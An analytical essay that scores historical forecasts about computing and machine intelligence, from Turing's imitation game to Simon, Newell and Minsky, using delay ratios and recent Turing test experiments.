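In 1962, Harry Olson, who led speech research at the electronics company RCA, predicted machines that would turn speech into text and translate it into written or spoken words in another language. He wrote that there appeared to be no doubt that companies would develop and sell them, because "all significant steps have been made toward this goal". In 2026 a phone can do all three jobs, but the important steps had not been made when Olson wrote. In 1997, Bell and Gray still described speech recognition as limited to narrow uses such as medical reports, with a useful speech typewriter expected by the end of the century.

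In 1960, after a year of speech research, Bell decided that useful progress would take another 20 years and left to design computers. He later estimated that it had taken almost twice as long. A panel of experts that the US Navy consulted in 1969 was more optimistic, expecting voice input and output to be in common use by 1978.

His record with hardware is very different. In 1975 he accurately forecast that a computer system then costing $1,000,000 would sell for $8,000 in 1997. He did not foresee that mass production would bring prices down further and lead to sales of 100 million personal computers a year. Bell and Gray write that his hardware forecasts were usually too conservative, while those of software milestones such as speech recognition were usually too optimistic.

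That distinction limits what Albright's 80 per cent can show. He attributed the success of computing forecasts to a steady fall in the cost of doing more of the same thing. This explains faster chips, larger memories and wider networks well. Making a machine understand speech was a different kind of problem, because nobody in 1962 knew how to do it, however much they spent. A forecast of machine intelligence was about computing, but like forecasts of hibernation, it depended on unsolved problems. It would be a mistake to give it an 80 per cent chance because a computing department published it.

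Bell and Gray chose three engineers they found interesting, so their examples are limited evidence. Still, the examples are hard to reconcile with Clarke's rule. Ramo's network was among the most sensible ideas in the collection and also the most accurate. Camras was right about shopping from home and wrong about lunch arriving by pipe, but a reader in 1962 had no obvious reason to find the second prediction much harder to believe.

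### How much depends on the scoring?

The studies report success rates from 14 to 89 per cent, and much of the spread comes from their rules. Albright averages the judges' scores, which is a small example. If four judges give a forecast 1 and four give it 3, the average is 2 and the forecast passes, although half the panel thinks it has not happened. If seven judges give 2 and one gives 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think it has happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging a ranked scale is technically improper but doubts that it changed the overall result much.

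The futurist Andy Hines scored the same 100 forecasts himself because the panel's result seemed low to him. He found that 49 per cent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 per cent were close. The 49 per cent figure supports the panel's result, but someone who wanted to make futurists look good could report 74 per cent by counting the near misses.

A forecast's measured accuracy depends most on the rules about timing. Kott and Perconti summarise a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which a forecast counted as successful only if the actual wait for the event was within 30 per cent of the predicted wait. A 20-year forecast therefore had to come true between years 14 and 26. Only 14 per cent of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead met this standard. Many of the others may have predicted the right direction but the wrong date.

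| Who scored the forecasts | Which forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from 1967, for 2000 | average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | about 45% |
| Hines | the same 100 | clearly happened by 2000 | 49%, or 74% with near misses |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from the 1990s, for 2020 | tested, on sale or in experimental use anywhere | 76% on average, with part marks |
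| Fye and colleagues | technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead | event within 30% of the forecast wait | 14% |

The accuracy that Kott and Perconti report also depends on how the forecasts are scored. It is 76 per cent on average, 81 per cent if every statement that is at least half true counts as correct, and 89 per cent if a forecast only has to point to an area of active and successful research. Under the last standard, a forecast of fusion power could have counted as correct for seventy years without anyone building a working power plant.

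Strict rules also have problems. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a follow-up study that treated every forecast as a statement about when something would first happen. Someone forecast in 1978 that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in work in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 per cent, so most people would call the forecast good, but the study marked it wrong because the rate had already reached 55 per cent in 1985.

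Vague wording is a harder problem because no scoring rule can fix it. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". It also lists forecasts that are precise enough to check, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Kott and Perconti discarded vague forecasts, which leaves a more careful group of forecasters than average. If judges keep the vague forecasts instead, they have to guess what the forecaster meant when they already know what happened.

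Most forecasters also left out how confident they were. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they gave each one an even chance, but a bad one if they were 90 per cent sure. Scoring people by the share of their forecasts that come true also gives easy forecasts as much weight as difficult ones, so anybody can score well by predicting that the world's population will grow.

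The most serious gap in the evidence on Clarke's claim is that none of these studies recorded how the forecasts sounded when people made them. The formula above needs the share of true forecasts that sounded fantastic and the share of false ones that did, and nobody has measured either. Measuring them now would introduce hindsight bias, since everyone available to ask knows how the twentieth century turned out. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on their list predicting them, which they call a profound limitation. Clarke, Newcomb and Popper would all have expected such cases.

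Even if someone measured the rest, what Clarke's claim implies would depend heavily on the base rate. If 45 per cent of forecasts came true, as on Kahn and Wiener's list, and the shares were the same as in the second invented example, a fantastic forecast would come true 53 per cent of the time and a sober one 33 per cent. With the 10 per cent assumed in that example, the figures were 13.5 and 6.3 per cent. Someone judging a fantastic forecast therefore needs to know how often forecasts of the same sort have come true, which will usually matter more than how it sounds.

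The wording of forecasts about machine intelligence often prevents even this. Open Philanthropy lists a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, counts as a high-IQ machine, or whether a program that could only pass IQ tests would. The forecast sounds fantastic enough for Clarke, but it is still impossible to say whether it came true by 2000.

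## Did Turing's forecast for the year 2000 come true?

Alan Turing's best-known forecast is easier to check because it includes numbers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits to play the imitation game well. After five minutes of questioning, an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification.

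In this game, the Turing test, the interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, and the person tries to help. The machine meets the 70 per cent mark if it fools the interrogator in three games out of ten. That is a low standard, because an interrogator who guessed at random would be wrong half the time.

Turing forecast how far programmers would get by 2000, but his standard for success was higher. He described a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. If men fool the interrogator half the time, the machine has to do so as well.

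Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast about language could come true even if no machine played the game well, so it needs a separate score.

Turing may have had a motive for sounding confident. His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing meant his paper less as philosophy than as "propaganda", to persuade people that computers were more than calculating engines (quoted in Copeland's introduction to a reprint of the paper).

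### A hundred years instead of fifty

Two years later, Turing gave a much longer estimate in a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing thought it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred".

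Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. She is right that he didn't expect a pass by then, but he did expect a machine to reach the 70 per cent mark. Turing's two estimates are compatible if the second was for a longer and harder examination. He may also have become more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a bad reception for the paper had made him "excessively cautious".

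### Storage arrived on time

A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes. If Turing meant only that such computers would exist, he was too cautious, because large computer centres had that much on disk by the 1970s. A stricter test is the working memory of an ordinary computer. When Microsoft released Windows XP in October 2001, it recommended 128 megabytes, which is just over a billion bits. By that test, the forecast took 51 years to come true instead of the predicted 50, a delay ratio of about 1.

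Turing was much less accurate if he meant that this would be enough storage, since the programs that now play the game well need thousands of times as much. As with Gordon Bell's forecasts, the software came later than predicted, even though the hardware was on time or early.

### What could programs do in 2000?

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, gave a bronze medal to the best chatbot and offered a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that fooled half the judges in the three-player game. The organisers tried games of 5 to 25 minutes, but no program won the silver, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026). A program that fooled a third of the judges would have met Turing's mark without earning the medal, so this doesn't quite settle the forecast, but it makes success by 2000 look unlikely.

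The organisers of a 2014 event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed his test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in its knowledge. The organisers relied on the 70 per cent figure, and Temtsin and colleagues object that they mistook a prediction for a pass mark. This is a good objection to the announcement, but it doesn't help Turing's critics, because 70 per cent is the right mark for scoring his prediction.

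Turing said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human, and IEEE Spectrum notes that these could include posing as a foreigner, so the disguise is a weaker objection than it seems. Still, this was one public event, and judges who expect little from a child are easy to satisfy.

In 2023 about 1.5 million people played an online game called *Human or Not?*, in which they chatted with a single partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person. They identified the chatbots correctly 60 per cent of the time. That is below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast, but the players had less than half the time he allowed and no human to compare with the machine.

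### The San Diego experiments

The first good evidence from the three-player game came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released two studies from the University of California San Diego. They published these with a third study in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). A large language model is a program that can hold a conversation after being trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

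The first two studies used 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with the other person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to choose the human. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages per conversation, so a typical interrogator asked each witness about four questions.

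Some models received only a basic prompt. They were told that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, and they were given recent news and details of the game. Others were also told to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. The last column comes from the third study, in which 205 other Prolific volunteers played for fifteen minutes.

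| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
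| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at telling it from a person, so a machine would also pass if interrogators clicked at random. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, was included to check for this. Interrogators picked it as the human in only 23 per cent of games, so they could tell a weak program from a person. They picked GPT-4.5 with its persona more often than they picked the real human.

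Turing's forecast required a win rate of only 30 per cent. Both models easily exceeded that with a persona. Without one, they exceeded it overall but fell short among the undergraduates. ELIZA came within three percentage points of it on Prolific, which suggests that Turing's threshold for 2000 was very low. But ELIZA's score may partly reflect when the experiment took place. Many people judged it human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one wrote that an AI wouldn't be "so rude". A judge in 2000 had never used a polite modern chatbot, so might have been harder to fool this way.

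### Thirty-six out of thirty-seven

Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They first reported their experiment in 2025 and revised the paper in August 2026. They argue that nobody had followed Turing's instructions. Earlier experimenters imposed time limits, although Turing set no length for the test itself. They used pass marks of 50 or 70 per cent, although he asked for a comparison with the man and the woman. Online experimenters also couldn't control what was happening around their volunteers.

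Both games took place in separate rooms, with no time limit, and each produced 37 usable trials. Each person took part only once, after practising with the chat program. In the game between a man and a woman, interrogators were right 16 times out of 37, or 43 per cent. When the language model GPT-4-Turbo played against a person, they were right 36 times out of 37, so the model failed badly by Turing's own standard.

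That result counts against the claim that language models in general had passed the test. It is weaker evidence against Turing's 1950 forecast, which specified five minutes, because nearly all the Canterbury games lasted longer.

### A test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) registered in advance a prediction that a model would fail in Finland. They expected this because there is much less Finnish than English training text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language.

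In May 2026, 36 volunteers completed an online game with no time limit. Each volunteer sent written questions to another volunteer and to ChatGPT 5.2, and saw both answers at the same time. The games took between 30 and 100 minutes. At the end, 17 volunteers correctly told the human from ChatGPT, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so they did no better than chance.

The judges often trusted the wrong clue. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial language as a sign of a human writer. They were right in only 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6, because the model was usually the one writing colloquially.

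The models tested with volunteers in San Diego needed a human to write a character for them. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. Segersven and Henttonen instead asked the model for a suitable prompt. The resulting prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. The researchers added only an instruction about length.

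That instruction may have helped the model, since it said to match the length of the human's answer, which a real impostor would not know. The sample is also small enough, at 33 decided games, that the judges' true accuracy could be about two-thirds. ELIZA was not included for comparison, so the results don't show whether these judges could catch a weak program.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

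Temtsin and colleagues suspect that the time limits helped the chatbots, because a short game leaves room for only a few questions and a chatbot can use up the clock with long replies. The evidence supports part of their argument. The best comparison is LLaMa on Prolific, where the prompt was the same in both studies. Its win rate fell from 65 per cent in five-minute games to 56 per cent in fifteen-minute games, while ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 per cent. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are consistent with their argument.

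Even so, game length can't explain most of the gap. The median game against the model in Canterbury lasted about twelve minutes, which is shorter than the fifteen-minute games that GPT-5 and LLaMa passed. In Canterbury, length did not predict whether interrogators were right, but they made only one mistake against the model, so this is weak evidence. The Finnish games were longer still.

The prompts are a better explanation. In San Diego, the persona alone raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent. The Canterbury researchers told GPT-4-Turbo that it was a student there and should make frequent grammatical errors. But they also told it to answer in no more than two sentences and "in formal language", nearly the opposite of the slang that worked in San Diego. Interrogators in San Diego cited a witness's writing style more often than any other reason for their verdicts.

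The models differed too. The Canterbury team chose GPT-4-Turbo partly because it cost less than GPT-4, and by August 2026 GPT-4-Turbo was several generations old. They suggest that their result may apply to other language models because progress has become incremental, but the results for GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 make that hard to believe.

Results also varied with the judges. Undergraduates in San Diego did better than the Prolific volunteers against every machine, possibly because they could ask a fellow student about campus life. Jones and Bergen had told their models which psychology courses were current to help with such questions. In Canterbury, the interrogators and human players also shared a university, and the model had to pretend to belong to it. Jones and Bergen found no consistent sign that people who knew more about language models were better at identifying them.

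An experiment that tested a current model with one prompt and varied only the time limit would separate these causes. On the present evidence, some language models can pass for human with some prompts and some judges, and the five-minute limit is not the reason.

### How late was Turing?

The delay ratio for the imitation game depends on which event fulfils the 1950 forecast.

| Evidence accepted | Year | Delay ratio |
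|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman | 2014 | 64 / 50 = 1.28 |
| Jones and Bergen | 2025 | 75 / 50 = 1.5 |
| Neither, nor any later test so far | not by 2026 | at least 76 / 50 = 1.52 |

The middle row is the most reasonable because Jones and Bergen used three players, ordinary interrogators and a five-minute limit, as Turing had specified. The best model far exceeded his mark. Turing was therefore right that a machine would reach it, but this took 50% longer than he expected.

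Someone who rejects the San Diego result gets almost the same ratio today, but that ratio is only a minimum. It would be 1.8 if the first acceptable result came in 2040. Until one came, the forecast might still turn out to be wrong in direction.

In 1952, Turing estimated that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to stand a chance with no questions barred. If the experiments of 2025 and 2026 count as meeting that standard, it took about 74 years, so the delay ratio is at most 0.74 and Turing was too pessimistic. If they don't count, he isn't wrong yet, because he named no latest date. The same experiments can make Turing look too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on which of his two statements a writer quotes.

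### Do people now speak of thinking machines?

Turing's forecast about language sounded strange at the time. One critic complained in *Can Machines Think* that it brought to mind "shapeless masses of metal cogitating in a Rodin-like manner". Some listeners to the 1952 broadcast told the BBC that thinking was a God-given privilege of man, but 54 per cent of those the BBC polled gave the programme one of the two top marks.

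The use of the word "thinking" did change. People say that a slow computer is thinking, and AI companies now sell models with a "thinking" mode. But Turing also predicted that people could speak this way without expecting to be contradicted, and that hasn't happened. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing test always meaningless*, describes a steady stream of claims from executives and researchers that language models think like humans, and he regards the people making them as gullible. Anyone who seriously claims in 2026 that machines think should still expect contradiction, as in 2000, so this forecast has a delay ratio of at least 1.52.

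Scoring the forecast properly would require a survey of educated opinion. A poll is a sensible way to check a forecast about what people will say, even though Turing thought it absurd to use something like a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think.

### Does a machine that passes think?

Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, but said in 1952 that he didn't want to define thinking. Copeland reads the paper as implying that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Turing pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine that thinks might lose because it thinks differently from a person. GPT-4-Turbo's failure in Canterbury is therefore poor evidence that it can't think.

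It is harder to say whether passing Turing's test is enough to show that a machine thinks. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine with a table listing a good reply to everything an interrogator might say, given the conversation so far. The machine would pass by looking up its replies, and hardly anyone would say that it was thinking.

Suppose an interrogator has 10,000 sensible things to say at each turn. The table would then need about 10<sup>16</sup> replies to cover four exchanges, the typical length of the five-minute games in San Diego, and about 10<sup>44</sup> to cover the eleven exchanges of a typical fifteen-minute game. Copeland answers that Turing only needed his criterion to work in the real world, where nobody could store or search such a table. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 405 billion adjustable numbers, far too few for even the smaller table, so it must produce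 its replies in some other way. This removes one reason for denying that it thinks, but doesn't prove that it thinks.

A more practical difficulty is that few interrogators ask the kind of questions Turing imagined, about sonnets, chess and sums. Only 12 per cent of the five-minute games involved questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent involved small talk. One of the most reliable reasons people gave for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something. To pass, a modern model has to give less knowledgeable answers than it could, much as Turing's imagined machine might pause over a sum and get it wrong.

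Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how human a machine seems, and that in 1950 a lack of intelligence was just the most obvious obstacle to seeming human. They don't think the models won by simple tricks alone, because a model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game to win. But ELIZA, which nobody credits with thought, did that in almost a quarter of its games.

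## How did the forecasts of Simon, Newell, Minsky and Good turn out?

Turing gave programmers fifty years to reach his mark, and they took about seventy-five. Other forecasters named much earlier dates. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Simon gave the speech, but he had worked out its content with Allen Newell, his partner on the Logic Theorist, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

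The blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts from the speech, which contained four forecasts for 1967:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
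4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

Simon reasoned from a distinction between two sorts of problem. A well-structured problem has numbers, a definite goal and a known method of calculation, like finding the cheapest delivery route. An ill-structured problem lacks at least one of these. Simon's example was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who is looking for words rather than numbers. Operations researchers had dealt with well-structured problems and left ill-structured ones to experienced managers. Simon thought computers could now start on ill-structured problems too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually find an answer without trying every possibility.

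He was extrapolating from a handful of recent programs. One had learned to tell pictures of the letter O from pictures of the letter A, another designed small electric motors to customers' orders, and the Logic Theorist searched for proofs. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

The mathematician Richard Bellman complained in a letter to the journal that the forecasts were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", according to Simon and Newell's (1958) summary in *Letter to the Editor---Reply*. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote more of the exchange in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. Bellman objected that Simon had said machines already existed "that think, that learn, and that create" without explaining what those words meant when applied to machines. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant exactly what they mean when applied to people.

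Bellman's criticism of one part of the speech was fair. Simon had also said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Unlike his chess forecast, this one had no date or test, so nobody can score it.

### Chess

Murray Campbell, one of the engineers who built IBM's Deep Blue, told a museum audience that chess had made a good challenge because there were human experts to play against and a rating scale to measure progress, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported. The same features make the forecast easy to check. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997, a contest that Hoekenga, in *Mind over Machine*, revisits ten years later. The delay ratio is:

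$$\frac{1997 - 1957}{1967 - 1957} = \frac{40}{10} = 4$$

Simon didn't think his chess forecast had turned out badly. In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon*, Gobet (2001) recalls him pointing out that 30 years instead of 10 was a rather small error. The wait was actually 40 years, and Simon had the right figure in an interview with *Omni* magazine, where he said the forecast was off by only a factor of 4. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, dates the interview to 1994, before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. Forty years from 1957 is 1997, so if Langlois has the year right, Simon's correction was a much better forecast than the original.

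The first of two objections to counting Deep Blue is that the world championship is only open to people, so no computer can literally win the title. Simon and Newell's forecast also made an exception in case the rules barred computers. Read that way, no result could contradict the forecast, so it isn't worth scoring. The most reasonable version that can be checked is that a computer would beat the champion in a match.

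The other objection comes from *Re*, a mailing-list message by Crocker (1997). He argued that IBM had built and tuned Deep Blue to beat one man, and that it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds that human challengers go through. The objection has some force, because six games against one opponent is a small sample. (Crocker was wrong to add that the chess federation FIDE recognised Kasparov as champion. Kasparov had left FIDE in 1993, and Anatoly Karpov held its title.) Someone who accepts the objection could instead date the forecast's fulfilment to 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, by then the undisputed champion. The ratio would then be 4.9, and the forecast would still count as late.

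Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second. Simon's own chess program, MATER, which he wrote with his son Peter and George Baylor, looked for checkmates by examining a few promising lines, using rules such as continuing to give check and leaving the opponent few possible moves. Gobet writes that Simon was pleased that his forecast was vindicated but disappointed that brute force had done it. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, a magazine article from about 2000, says that most people soon took the match as proof only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation.

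The chess forecast did not specify a method, so Deep Blue fulfilled it even though it relied on brute force. But in 1957 Simon had offered chess programs as a sign that heuristics would soon cope with ill-structured problems in general. Deep Blue's success does not support that inference, because fast search through legal moves does not help with ill-structured problems such as setting a sick-leave policy.

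In 1998 a philosopher at Buffalo emailed Simon to ask where the chess forecast had appeared. Their exchange was published as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. That assessment is generous, since at least three of the four had missed their deadline.

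### Which theorem counts?

The second forecast is harder to score because it contains the words "discover", "important" and "new". Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, suggests that the best match is a 1996 proof about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not" that logicians and circuit designers use.

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins, then at Harvard, asked whether three short laws are enough to produce the whole of Boolean algebra. Two of the laws say that order and grouping make no difference when things are joined by "or". The third, with ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", is:

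$$\neg(\neg(x \lor y) \lor \neg(x \lor \neg y)) = x$$

This law holds in ordinary logic. If x is true, then "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true, so their negations are both false. Joining these negations with "or" gives false, and the outer "not" makes that true, which matches x. If x is false, exactly one of those two statements is true, so exactly one of their negations is true. Joining the negations then gives true, and the outer "not" makes that false, which matches x.

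The hard question is whether, conversely, every system that obeys the three laws is a Boolean algebra. A program at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, proved that it is. If that proof fulfils the forecast, the ratio is 39 divided by 10, or 3.9.

Sullivan points out that the program proved the theorem but didn't discover it, since Robbins had posed the question. Simon might have replied that the same speech uses "discover" to mean finding a proof rather than checking one. The importance of the result is also debatable. Sullivan quotes Argonne's press release, which says that the problem had puzzled mathematicians for over 60 years and that some of the great ones had worked on it. But Argonne was announcing its own success, and an old problem isn't necessarily important.

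An earlier candidate is the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. The theorem is certainly important, and counting it would give a ratio of 1.9. But people devised the argument and used a computer to check very many cases. Simon had explicitly excluded that kind of checking when he said the Logic Theorist did more than verify proofs.

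Claims from 2025 and 2026 show why such results need checking. Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician, left more than a thousand problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the language model GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Three months later the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved another of the problems more or less on their own. This solution seems to have been new, but Erdős's problems vary greatly in difficulty, and some had received little attention.

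Checking the reasoning is often the easier part. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the last. This removes most doubt about the reasoning, although a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the claimed theorem. The check can't show whether the theorem is new or important.

The Robbins proof fulfills the forecast, though late, if the machine didn't also have to pose the question. A reader who thinks it did can treat the forecast as still open, with a ratio of at least 6.9 (69 years divided by 10). The choice of theorem changes the ratio more than any dispute about chess does, but the forecast missed its date in either case.

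### Music and psychology

Simon supported the music forecast by mentioning that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois already composed music, "using I believe, the counterpoint of Palestrina". He relied on a "competent judge" who had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting.

The forecast makes critics the judges but doesn't specify which critics, how many must agree, or whether they may know that a machine wrote the piece. Knowing could change their verdict a good deal, for the same reason that people stopped calling draughts programs intelligent. In 1994 Simon said that all his predictions except the one about chess had come true, but he was not a neutral judge.

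A blind test at the University of Oregon in 1997 was fairer. The audience heard three keyboard pieces, one by Bach, one by a music professor writing in Bach's style, and one by a program that the composer David Cope had written. The listeners voted that the program's piece was the real Bach. That result would put the ratio at about 4. But the listeners were not critics, and mistaking an imitation for Bach isn't quite the same as valuing it. Cope had also spent years on the program and chose which of its pieces to present, so it's debatable how much of the composing the computer did. A reasonable guess is that the forecast came true late, but the evidence doesn't strongly favor any single year.

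The psychology forecast did worst. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe how slowly psychologists took up the idea of theories as programs. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach, owned a computer in the 1960s, but 56 of the 83 hours it ran in an average week went on debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969 the centre was using it to run experiments rather than to simulate thought.

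Opinion changed after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon estimated that the number of researchers at his own university, Carnegie Mellon, studying the mind as an information processor had doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979. If "psychology" meant the study of reasoning and memory, a generous scorer might say the forecast came true in about 1980, for a ratio of 2.3. But Simon and Newell's forecast covered most theories in psychology, which also includes the study of personality, child development, mental illness and social life. Most theories in those fields have never been programs or statements about programs.

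The forecast also looks wrong about the direction psychology later took, although nobody seems to have counted the theories. According to Gobet, Simon was disappointed in his last years that connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units, and then neuroscience were overtaking his kind of psychology. Simon could have claimed connectionist models as a partial success, since they run as programs, but that would still leave out most of psychology.

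### Any work a man can do

In 1960, by Muehlhauser's dating, Simon made a bigger claim, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". American Heritage places the promise in the late 1960s and the deadline in 1985, probably because a book of Simon's essays appeared in 1965. The choice of date makes little difference to the score. If the forecast is still unmet, the ratio of elapsed to predicted time is at least 3.3 (66 years divided by 20) counting from 1960, or 3.05 counting from 1965.

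People usually quote the sentence without the surrounding passage, which is about comparative advantage, the economists' principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it, even if someone else is better at everything. In another essay of the same year, which Langlois discusses, Simon explained the principle with made-up numbers. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, an hour of computer time saves a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation. A company with limited computer time will therefore spend it on the accounts and keep employing stenographers.

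On this reasoning, Simon expected people to keep jobs done in rough and varied surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment. He also expected them to keep some problem solving that has no set procedure, and face-to-face services.

Muehlhauser takes this passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting anything like human-level machine intelligence. The passage does show that Simon did not expect everyone to be out of work by 1980, but it is less clear that it weakens his technical claim. Simon separated what machines would be able to do "technologically" from what people would go on doing "economically", and comparative advantage applies only to the second. He was just as bold in the other essay, where he expected the technical means to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" to exist in "much less than twenty-five years", and said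 it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade.

Simon's economic forecast turned out better. Langlois thinks the 1960 essay holds up remarkably well, because Simon foresaw people moving out of assembly work and routine maintenance and into design, management and personal service. But this doesn't show that his technical forecast was right. Simon argued that people would keep these jobs even though machines could do them, whereas for most of the next sixty years people kept them because machines couldn't. He was also wrong about stenographers, whose number was supposed to rise in his example but who mostly disappeared.

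Whether any machine of late 2026 meets the original wording for desk work depends on how much supervision the scorer allows. Language models can draft a contract, write a program or summarise a year of accounts, but someone usually has to check the result. No machine meets the wording for manual work. For example, no robot can do what a plumber does in an unfamiliar house, which is to squeeze under the sink, find the leak and free a corroded nut without breaking the pipe.

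Robots do best where people have arranged the surroundings to suit them, as in factories and warehouses. Simon's explanation was that engineers can make a machine work in a complicated environment either by making the machine more flexible or by making the environment simpler. Langlois compares these options to an explorer crossing rough country on foot and a railway company laying track. Simon also wrote in 1960 that engineers were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than the brain. He was right about the order, but his forecast that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years required replacing the eyes, hands and legs too.

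### Minsky's generation

Marvin Minsky gave machines more time in his forecasts. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". They had not done so by the time he died in 2016, but because he said only that they "may", his statement is almost impossible to prove wrong.

Minsky was firmer in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and nobody thought the problem was substantially solved then. American Heritage quotes Minsky saying as early as 1982 that the problem was one of the hardest science had ever undertaken.

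By 2026 the first half of the forecast has become a reasonable claim. Machines work in mathematics, law, translation, programming and medicine, and it is hard to name a compartment of intellect that they haven't entered. But "substantially solved" suggests mastering these fields, which is a higher standard than entering them. The ratio is between 1.9 and 2.2 if GPT-4 met the forecast in 2023, and at least 2.0 to 2.4 if nothing has met it yet. Minsky was therefore out by a factor of about two in either case, or perhaps more if the higher standard takes a long time to reach.

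### Did Minsky say "three to eight years"?

The most damaging quotation attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970, in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself and become a genius within months.

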